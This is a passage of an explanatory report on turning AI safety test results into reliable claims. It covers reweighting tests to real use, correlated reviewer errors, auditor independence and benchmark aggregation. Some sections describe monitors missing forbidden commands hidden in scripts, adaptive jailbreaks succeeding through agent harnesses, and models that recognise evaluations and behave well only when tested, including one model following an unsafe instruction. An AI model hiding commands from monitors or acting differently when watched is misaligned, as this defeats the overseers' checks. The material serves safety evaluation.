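Kaur works out these limits only for clean results from benchmarks and red-team tests. Studies of a model's internal workings, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and expert judgement would each need their own calculation. Kaur also leaves open how to combine the limits for different kinds of evidence. The company can't simply add up the bits from its agent trials, monitor test and sandbox inspection. Adding bits is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the ratios compare the same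 hypotheses and account for any dependence between the results.

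## Applying test results to real conditions of use

The company's 500 clean trials put an upper bound of 0.60% on how often its agent sends a forbidden command in jobs like the ones tested. To use these trials to bound the rate on other jobs, the company needs to add a linking assumption, a premise that connects behaviour under test conditions to behaviour in real use.

### Why a linking assumption is necessary

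Kaur proves with a counterexample that a system can pass a test and still cause harm in most real use. The system in the example causes harm on only one kind of request, which makes up one in a million of the prompts the test draws from but 99% of real requests. A test of 500 prompts will find no harm 99.95% of the time. A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of prompts, the harmful kind can be so rare that the test will probably miss it.

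Few real systems are that extreme, so it matters how closely a test resembles real use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a measure of shared wording, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts but 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A measure of shared meaning gave almost the same figures.

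This gap is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may seem, because the real queries came from ordinary use, and a list of harmful requests should differ from those. A claim about attackers depends on how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Even if the wording were similar, the harm rates might differ.

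A linking assumption can be numerical. Suppose no kind of job is more than five times as common in real use as in the test, and the agent behaves the same way on each kind in both. Then the real rate can't exceed five times the test rate, and the company's 0.60% gives an upper bound of 3% in real use. Kaur's counterexample far exceeds this limit, since its harmful requests are almost a million times as common in real use as in the test.

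### Reweighting by kind of use

When the test covers the same kinds of case as real use but in different proportions, the standard method is to divide use into strata, or groups of similar cases. The tester estimates the rate *r* in each stratum and weights it by *w*, the stratum's share of real use:

real rate = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

The company's monitor caught 90% of the forbidden commands that engineers planted. Suppose they planted 200, and a pilot of release 4.1 then showed how the agent itself sends commands.

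| Form of command | Planted | Missed | Miss rate | Share of the agent's commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly | 150 | 6 | 4% | 40% |
| Inside a script | 50 | 14 | 28% | 60% |

The reweighted miss rate is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 28% = 18.4%, so the company should expect the monitor to catch about 82% of forbidden commands. This estimate assumes that the agent's forbidden commands take the same forms as its other commands. It is uncertain by about 7.6 percentage points either way, mostly because commands inside scripts carry 60% of the weight but only 50 of them were planted. Planting more commands inside scripts would reduce this uncertainty most.

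Now suppose the pilot also shows that 10% of commands come from background programs, a form the engineers never planted. The two tested forms then make up 36% and 54% of use and contribute 16.6 points to the miss rate. Background programs could add between 0 and 10 points, so the total lies between 16.6% and 26.6%, and further tests of the other two forms can't remove that ten-point uncertainty. Leaving out background programs and rescaling the other two forms would give 18.4% again, but only by assuming that the monitor's miss rate on background programs is the same as on the rest.

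Untested strata matter even more for rare harms. The company allows damage in one job in 10,000. If one job in 1,000 is of an untested kind, the agent might do damage on all of those jobs, which would be ten times the limit. The company would have to test those jobs, block them or exclude them from its claim.

The weights can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If a chatbot got 10% of such conversations wrong, those errors would add about 0.05 percentage points to its overall error rate in the earlier week and more than 0.5 on Election Day.

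### When reweighting is valid

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when researchers may carry the result of an experiment over to a new population, which they call transportability. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, the answer is:

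*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means giving treatment *x*, *z* is age, and the star marks New York. This is the strata formula again, with rates from one city and weights from the other. It is valid only if the rate within each stratum is the same in both cities and the treatment doesn't affect which stratum a person is in. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example of each condition failing.

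In one example, the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect the outcome, but it is related to age, which does. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would make it wrong. If the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, the result does need correcting. The researchers can't tell from the recorded data which situation they are in. The company would have the same problem if it sorted jobs by the length of their instructions when difficulty is what makes the agent go wrong. Instructions might be long in the test because the job is hard, but long in the office only because the manager writes at length.

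In the other example, the treatment changes which stratum a person is in, as when a drug alters a blood marker that affects the disease. The weights must then describe people in the new population who take the drug. The agent also affects the company's strata, because it decides whether to put a command in a script. Shares taken from release 4.0, or from human engineers, could therefore be wrong for release 4.1.

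Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a marker points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Researchers can simply reweight the results by age only if no marker points to the outcome. If markers point to every variable, researchers can learn nothing about the new population from the experiment and have to start again there.

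People have to work out for themselves where the markers belong in the diagram, which is usually the hard part, but drawing it forces them to state their assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Warning that results may not generalise is an example of declaring a threat. The company should put the assumption itself in its evidence graph as a side-claim.

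### Changes in the environment

Reweighting test results corrects for a different mix of cases in real use, but not for changes in how the system behaves on the same case. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested or if it runs inside a different product.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems through the developer interface (API) and through the finished chatbots. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across nine benchmarks. Subtracting 3.4 points from an API score would not reliably predict the chatbot score, because the gap reached 28.4 points in one case and the chatbot scored higher in others. On a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.1 points higher than the smaller Haiku 4.5 through the API but 0.7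 points lower in the chatbot.

The researchers also added what is publicly known of the chatbots' standing instructions to the API prompts. For the five systems they could check, the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Some of the gap may exist because the chatbots use slightly different models, which the companies don't disclose.

The choice of interface also matters when interpreting Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), which covers seven AI platforms. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and for Claude the figure was one in three. The announcement doesn't specify whether the researchers used Claude through its website or its developer interface.

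Claude could give different results on its website than through the developer interface. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes Claude.ai's instructions on political neutrality and its banners that direct voters to a reliable source. If half of the Claude answers came through the developer interface, an overall error rate of one in three would be compatible with any rate from 0% to 67% on the website. This doesn't show that the website's rate is lower, and the chatbots that Wang and colleagues tested mostly did worse than the APIs.

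Asking Claude a large sample of the same questions on the website would settle most of that uncertainty, but it would leave two other assumptions untested. The testers took their questions word for word from Google's search suggestions, and people may ask a chatbot differently. The testers also judged only the answers, but a banner might stop a voter from relying on a wrong answer even if the answer stayed the same.

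Some differences between test conditions and real use are small. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 160 people asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory on and off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The analysis is preliminary, but it suggests that a test without memory would measure average slant roughly correctly.

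Whether to test a model with its safeguards on depends on the claim the test is meant to support. In its April update, Anthropic reports that its latest models, with safeguards on, refused nearly every task in a test of automated influence campaigns. Without safeguards, two models completed more than half the tasks. The first result is relevant to the product as sold, and the second to what someone could do after getting around the safeguards.

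*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that giving models tools they could run changed how safely the models behaved, even with the same prompts and policies. The experiment used one simulated financial setting, so it doesn't show whether models behave the same way with live tools. A simulation that leaves out delays, errors and half-finished changes could miss the situations in which an agent improvises.

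The same study counts attempts separately from effects, because a guardrail can block harm without stopping the model's attempts to cause it. Testers should record both, because if the real system has a different guardrail, the number of attempts is still a useful starting point, but the number of harmful effects may mainly reflect the old guardrail.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

An agent can do damage even when each of its parts passes its own test. Suppose an engineer asks the company's agent to clear out old files. The request gives the model no reason to refuse, but the model mistakes another team's folder for an old one. The monitor checks for suspicious commands, so it doesn't flag an ordinary deletion. The deletion tool then works correctly and removes the folder.

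Once the parts of a system are connected, each receives inputs from the others, and these may differ from the inputs in its own test. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers and concludes that testers need to examine whole runs of an agent in context. Three case studies, from medicine, industry and transport, illustrate the argument. They include constructed defects and illustrative thresholds, and the paper labels them "not empirical evidence".

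In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to several OpenAI models, first without a harness and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. The table shows how often the models complied. In the adaptive attack, a program rewords each request in response to the model's earlier answers.

| Setup | GPT-5.2, direct request | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive attack |
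|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 60% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 60% | 26% |
| Biomni | 24% | 56% | 28% |
| STELLA | 2% | 54% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 38% | 8% |

Inferring the agents' safety from the first row would have given badly wrong results in most cases. A fixed correction would not help, because the harness that did the most harm in the first column did the least in the other two. The CACTUS harness even made GPT-5.2 safer against the adaptive attack, cutting the attack's success rate from 56% to 36%. The exact figures are less certain than the pattern, since the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once and used GPT-5.5 as the judge throughout.

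The researchers don't know which features of the harnesses caused the changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) points out that this is a general difficulty, because each scaffold brings its own internal prompts and a measured effect is therefore the effect of the whole scaffold. The DrugAgent result therefore doesn't show that access to tools makes GPT-5.2 comply.

Component tests are still useful because they usually need fewer resources than full runs and help to find the source of a failure. Lee, Sriram and Erichson recommend always testing the model alone as well, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the harness introduced a weakness or the model already had it.

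### When a result expires

A test result describes the system as it was when it was tested. Lee, Sriram and Erichson advise repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the software that coordinates them changes. That is a sensible default, but some results don't depend on every part, so the company could decide in advance which results each change would affect.

| Change | What lapses | What restores it |
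|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent trials and the monitor's expected catch rate, since the new model may write different commands | New trials of the whole agent, and new planted commands that resemble its own |
| New instructions | The agent trials, and the shares used to weight the monitor's results | New trials and a short pilot to update the shares |
| New tool or permission | The agent trials and the sandbox inspection | Trials on jobs that can use the tool, a sample of other jobs, and a new inspection |
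| New monitor | The catch rate and any trials run with the old monitor on | New planted commands and trials of the whole agent |
| Different mix of jobs | The weights, but not the rates within strata | Reweighting, plus tests of any new kind of job |

The last row assumes that only the mix has changed. If the new jobs also leave material in the agent's memory, its behaviour on old jobs may change.

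Trials of an old version can support a claim about a new version only with another linking assumption, that the change made no relevant difference. A good way to check this assumption is to run both versions on the same jobs, which must include those where the change is most likely to matter.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that many updates happen without notice, so even a model with a fixed name can change between tests. A company that rents its model could repeat a small set of jobs every day to check for changes. It should track common behaviour, such as the number of steps per job or the share of commands inside scripts, because this would reveal many changes sooner than rare failures would. If an update raised the rate of forbidden commands from zero to 1%, for example, a run of 50 jobs would miss it about 60% of the time. A clear shift in common behaviour would be a reason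 to repeat the full test.

Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of their 262 papers dealt mainly with changes over time. They also describe how a safety file can stay formally valid after changes to the tools or workflows have undermined its evidence. Regulators of medical AI expect developers to control such changes, but Mirto and colleagues found little guidance on which changes to an agent should trigger a new test. The company should therefore record these triggers with each result in its evidence graph before release, when nobody yet has a reason to argue that a particular update is too small to require a new test.

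## Allowing for results that are not independent

The company scored its 500 agent trials with a log checker and tested its monitor on planted commands. If it built both tools on the same language model and gave them the same description of a forbidden command, both might miss a deletion disguised as a routine backup. The checker would record a clean trial, and the monitor would let the same command through in real use. A single mistake could therefore make both results wrong, even though they would seem to support each other.

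Results can also share prompts, a test harness, an assumption about attackers, or the staff who interpret the logs. Agreement between two results is strong evidence for a claim only if they would be unlikely to agree if the claim were false. A shared weakness makes them more likely to agree even when it is false.

### The chance that two reviewers miss the same fault

A reviewer here can be a person, a program or a test. Suppose reviewer A misses a fault with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and reviewer B with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>.

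1. If they miss faults independently, the chance that both miss is *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub>.
2. The covariance of their misses is the amount by which the true chance of a joint miss exceeds that product.
3. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)) and √(*p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)).

Rearranging gives:

P(both miss) = *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>))

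If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | B misses a fault that A missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches almost half of what the first misses, but the pair misses 5.5 times as many faults as an independent pair would.

When one reviewer is better than another, the weaker one can miss everything the better one misses even if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is only moderate. If A misses 10% of faults and B misses 30%, the share missed by both can't exceed 10%, so ρ can't exceed about 0.51. At that value, B catches none of the faults that A misses, so adding B's review doesn't help.

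### Separate teams, same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

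The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The programmers' different backgrounds didn't prevent this, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities. In one case, programmers forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one problem, and that voting might still be useful even if less reliable than the theory predicted.

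Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input *x*. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

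The first term is the prediction for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions would cut that rate by a factor of more than 100,000 if failures were independent, but cuts it by a factor of only about 100 when some inputs are harder than others.

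Two red teams that never meet can still miss the same data leak, because a leak that is hard to find is hard for both. Keeping the teams apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but having them use different methods can help more, provided that the leaks one method tends to miss are easy to find with the other.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. On 429 inputs, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Even among the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for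 the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting errors that only one program made, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and no group of three failed more than 419 times. But nearly every group that failed at all failed on about 419 inputs, because two or more of its members had made the same mistake.

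### Nine judges with about two votes

Testers often ask several language models to judge the same outputs, and treat agreement between them as confirmation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

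The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so by the formula for effective sample size, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Unanimity was still informative, since a typical judge was right only about 68% of the time.

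The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible. However, the judges were also worth only about two independent votes when the task was instead to choose the better of two responses.

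*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and also found that their errors overlap. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, measurements on older models will understate how much the errors of current models overlap.

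Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. A safety team that uses one model to check a smaller model from the same company should expect this bias.

Using a different type of judge may not make the results independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a second kind of judge, decision models, made correlated errors. The cause could have been similar training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions in the scoring rules or reluctance to give top marks, but the data couldn't show which.

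### When a second line of argument lowers confidence

Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate arguments, called legs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that diverse sub-arguments might similarly raise confidence in AI safety cases. Littlewood and Wright worked out how much confidence a second leg adds in an idealised case in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007).

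Their claim is that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The testing leg of the argument relies on an oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, much as a judge does in an AI test. The verification leg is a proof that the program matches its written specification. The oracle and the specification could both be wrong, and an assessor who doubts one may have reason to doubt the other.

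In one example, each leg of the argument alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. Using both reduces the doubt to 0.045, a large improvement but still about three times the 0.014 that multiplying the two doubts would give. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the oracle and the specification are both wrong. In another example, the oracle is wrong half the time when the specification is wrong, but only an eighth of the time when the specification is right. Adding the verification leg then reduces doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062.

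A second leg can even do harm. In a third example, successful verification alone raises confidence from 0.80 to 0.966, and 10,006 tests without a failure raise it to 0.9996. With both, confidence is 0.967, so verification has undone most of what the tests achieved. This happens in three steps:

1. Few systems are good enough to pass verification against a correct specification, but Littlewood and Wright assume that any system would pass against a wrong one.
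2. A pass is therefore surprising, and it raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%.
3. A wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle in this example, so the clean tests lose much of their value too.

Littlewood and Wright found these figures by numerical search and doubt that real experts would hold all the beliefs involved, but the reasoning still applies to AI tests. Suppose the company runs a second log checker and it also flags nothing. If such checkers normally raise a few false alarms, no flags from either might mean that the description of a forbidden command they share is faulty. Planting some forbidden commands in the logs would help the company find out.

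### Why more reviewers may not help

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a model of common causes from reliability engineering to study audits of AI agents. With probability γ, something that the reviewers share makes all of them miss a fault. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that all *k* reviewers miss it is:

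γ + (1 − γ)*q*<sup>*k*</sup>

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but does not change γ. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat Kohli's panel as equivalent to two votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. They also assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults. With these values, γ is about 4.6% in their model.

The same correlation could arise without any shared component, because some faults are harder to find than others, as Eckhardt and Lee described. The table compares the two explanations.

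| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, shared cause | All miss, varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 4.64% | 0.94% |

A shared cause and varying difficulty predict the same results for one or two reviewers, so measurements on pairs cannot tell them apart. Going from two reviewers to nine would remove almost none of the joint misses if the cause is shared, but four-fifths of them if difficulty varies. To find out which explanation applies, testers need at least three reviewers on the same set of known faults. Kohli's judges were classifying sentences, so their correlation may not carry over to finding faults in agents.

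### Three kinds of independence

Sharing a model is only one way for an auditor to lack independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three points:

| Kind of independence | Question | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who controls and pays the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A third party appoints and pays the auditor |
| Substrate | Which models, tools, safeguards and hosting do auditor and agent share? | All of them | No shared learned component, and a separate route to the data |
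| Evidence | Who could alter the records unnoticed? | The agent, whose own account is the record | Nobody short of an attacker who defeats the secure hardware that produces the records |

They combine the grades with a weakest-link rule, which sets the overall grade to the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the agent's own model and relies on the agent's account of events, the grade for principal independence is 3 and the other two are 0. The overall grade is therefore 0, whereas the mean would be 1. The rule makes sense because a dishonest company needs only one weakness to exploit. An auditor under its control will approve anything, one that shares the agent's model will tend to miss what the agent misses, and falsified records can support any conclusion.

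Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the chance of detecting the hardest of four kinds of fault under all 64 combinations of grades. With everything on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean grade overstated that chance in 92.2% of combinations and the lowest grade in 26.6%. These figures come from assumed parameters, such as an internal team reporting 60% of the faults it catches, rather than from measurements of real audits. The assumptions also favour a pessimistic rule, because they set the chance of detection at zero in 40 of the 64 combinations, and the mean is bound to be too high in 39 of those.

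Multiplying the grades overstated the chance less often than taking the minimum did (15.6% of the time), but understated it more often. The minimum can also rank audits in the wrong order, because a 2 for one kind of independence may not be worth the same as a 2 for another. For example, an audit graded 1, 3 and 3 had a 51.6% chance of detecting the hardest fault, while an audit graded 2 on all three had a 45.8% chance. Auditors should therefore report all three grades along with the lowest.

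A weakest-link rule suits conditions that must all hold. The company would be wrong to rate its protection no higher than the weakest of its agent, monitor and sandbox, because damage happens only if all three fail.

### When a model recognises the test

Even if trials, red-team attacks and outside evaluations use different prompts, judges and staff, the system may recognise them all as tests, which would give them a shared weakness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because testers are watching, or badly because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports signs that the model recognised evaluations, so the possibility is relevant to current systems.

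A calculation shows why more tests of the same kind don't remove this doubt. Suppose an assessor gives an 80% chance that an agent is acceptable, a 10% chance that it is unsafe and behaves the same way everywhere, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but behaves well in anything resembling a test. Enough clean trials will practically rule out the second possibility. The other two stay in the ratio 80 to 10, so the chance that the agent is hiding its behaviour rises from 10% to 11% and stays there however many clean trials follow.

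It is unclear how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks in simulated robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the most obviously dangerous. Overall, the study found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response to the evaluation might be to refuse, but then followed the unsafe instruction.

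*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. A model that can label a prompt as a test when asked may not use that knowledge while working. Comparing the agent's behaviour on test jobs with its behaviour on copies of real ones is a useful check, although the agent may recognise the copies as tests too. The company's sandbox inspection avoids this problem because whether a network route is open does not depend on how the agent behaves.

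### A practical check for dependence

The company can list what each pair of its results shares. For every shared item, it should ask whether one mistake there would make both results look better than they should.

| Shared item | How it could spoil both results | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or jobs | Both leave out the same hard cases | Write new jobs from pilot records |
| Judge | It fails to recognise the same harmful outputs | Have people label a sample from each test |
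| Harness | A logging error hides failures | Repeat some trials in other software |
| Model family | Attacker, judge and monitor have the same blind spots | Plant known faults and count joint misses |
| Assumptions | Both use the same wrong definition of harm | Ask an outsider to write a definition independently |
| Staff | The same people explain away odd results | Have someone else read the raw logs |
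| Test recognition | The agent behaves well in both | Add evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour |

Each shared item that matters should appear once in the evidence graph, as a side-claim with links to both results.

Planted faults can also be used to roughly estimate the correlation between two tools' misses. Suppose the company plants 100 forbidden commands, and its monitor and log checker each miss ten. If the misses were independent, both tools would miss about one of the same commands. If they both miss the same six, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.56. If they miss none of the same commands, the true rate of shared misses could still be as high as 3%, which would mean a correlation of about 0.2. The estimate also applies only to faults like the planted ones.

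When nobody can measure the correlation, the safe assumption is that the second reviewer catches nothing the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, that means planning for a joint miss rate of 10%, rather than the 1% expected if the reviewers were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander are similarly cautious when a supplier won't disclose which model its auditing tool uses. On the principle that "unknown is not independent", they cap the grade for substrate independence at 1.

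The next test should then share as little as possible with the existing ones. The company could write a simple program that compares every file outside the agent's job before and after each trial. Because the program uses no language model and needs no description of a forbidden command, it would detect the missing file even if both the log checker and the monitor missed a disguised deletion. Running another 500 trials scored by the same log checker would not reduce the doubt about that checker.

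## Putting different scores on one scale

Tests that have little in common usually don't share a unit. The company has a count of forbidden commands, a catch rate and an inspection report, and a capability benchmark would add a percentage of correct answers. Anyone who wants a single figure has to decide how much a change on one test is worth on another. There are four common ways to make that decision.

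| Method | Inputs | Formula | Output | Assumption about units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled average | Scores, plus a low and a high reference point for each test | Mean of (score − low)/(high − low) | A score, usually from 0 to 1 | The distance between the reference points is worth the same on every test |
| Mean win rate | The order of *M* models on each test | Mean of (models beaten)/(*M* − 1) | Average share of rivals beaten | Every win counts equally, however narrow |
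| Rank aggregation by majority | The order of the models on each test | A goes above B if A wins on more tests | A ranking without distances, if the votes are consistent | As above |
| Latent-ability model | Scores, including some from models that took several tests | An S-shaped curve of ability minus difficulty | An ability for each model and a difficulty for each test | One ability drives all the scores |

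### Averages depend on the reference points

Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding test and 40 on a law test, while model B scores 80 and 48. A has the higher plain average, 65 against 64. Now suppose the scores of all the models tested run from 50 to 100 in coding and from 30 to 50 in law. If each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A gets 0.8 in coding and 0.5 in law, while B gets 0.6 and 0.9. B now has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.65, because this rescaling makes one point in law count as much as two and a half points in coding.

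Adding a third model can reverse the order again. If it scores 0 in law and 70 in coding, the law range widens to 50 points and A leads by 0.80 to 0.78. Fixed reference points prevent this. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, the low point could be 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the high point could be 100%. The tester still has to assume that the distance between the low and high points is worth the same on every test.

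A composite score also doesn't show where a difference comes from. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. Fable could be slightly better at everything, or much better at a few things and worse at others. The index also leaves out price, which averaged $26.54 per task for Fable and $4 for Astra.

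### A third model can change who wins

The mean win rate counts only wins, so it avoids comparing units. Stanford's HELM project has used it to rank models. If models finish in the order A, B, C on three tests and B, C, A on two, their mean win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

| Model | Share of rivals beaten on the three tests | On the two tests | Mean win rate | Mean win rate without C |
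|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |

B leads only because C is in the comparison. A beats B on most tests, but B beats C on all five and A beats C on only three, so including C helps B more. A developer could exploit this by entering a second, weaker model that always loses to its main model but sometimes beats a rival.

Averaging the models' ranks has the same defect. When there are no ties, the mean win rate equals (*M* − average rank)/(*M* − 1), so the two methods put the models in the same order.

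Comparing the models in pairs, with the winner of each pair decided by a majority of tests, would put A first with or without C, because A beats each of the others on three of the five tests. But pairwise majorities can form a cycle. If three tests rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tests to one.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) writes his setting as a function *F* that takes *n* people's rankings and returns one:

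*F*: (≥<sub>1</sub>, ≥<sub>2</sub>, …, ≥<sub>*n*</sub>) ↦ ≥

For AI benchmarks, tests take the place of people and models take the place of the options they rank. With at least three models, no *F* can meet all of these conditions:

- It returns a consistent ranking for every possible combination of test rankings.
- If every test puts A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how the tests order A and B.
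- No single test settles the result regardless of the others.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) classifies the theorem as a trade-off because a designer has to give up at least one desirable property. Mean win rates violate the third condition, and majority voting violates the first.

Numerical scores carry more information than rankings, but that alone doesn't solve Arrow's problem. In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's setting to numerical utilities and showed that the impossibility remains unless the units on different people's scales are comparable. Averaging test scores therefore avoids the problem only by assuming comparable units, and the A and B example shows how much the result can depend on that assumption.

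Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt measured the effect on real benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They count a benchmark as diverse if its tests rank the models differently, and as unstable if its overall ranking shifts after changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding other models to a benchmark that combines rankings. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were less stable. If every test ranked the models in the same order, the overall ranking would be perfectly stable, but a single test would be enough to produce it.

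*Beyond Arrow* (2026) belongs to a line of work that looks for conditions that make consistent rankings possible. It cites an older theorem by Sen. With an odd number of tests and no ties, majority voting gives a consistent ranking if, in every group of three models, at least one model is never first, never last or never in the middle on any test. The five tests above meet this condition because none puts C first. The circular example fails it because each model takes every place once. A tester can check the condition on existing results, but adding a test or model may break it.

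### Item response theory

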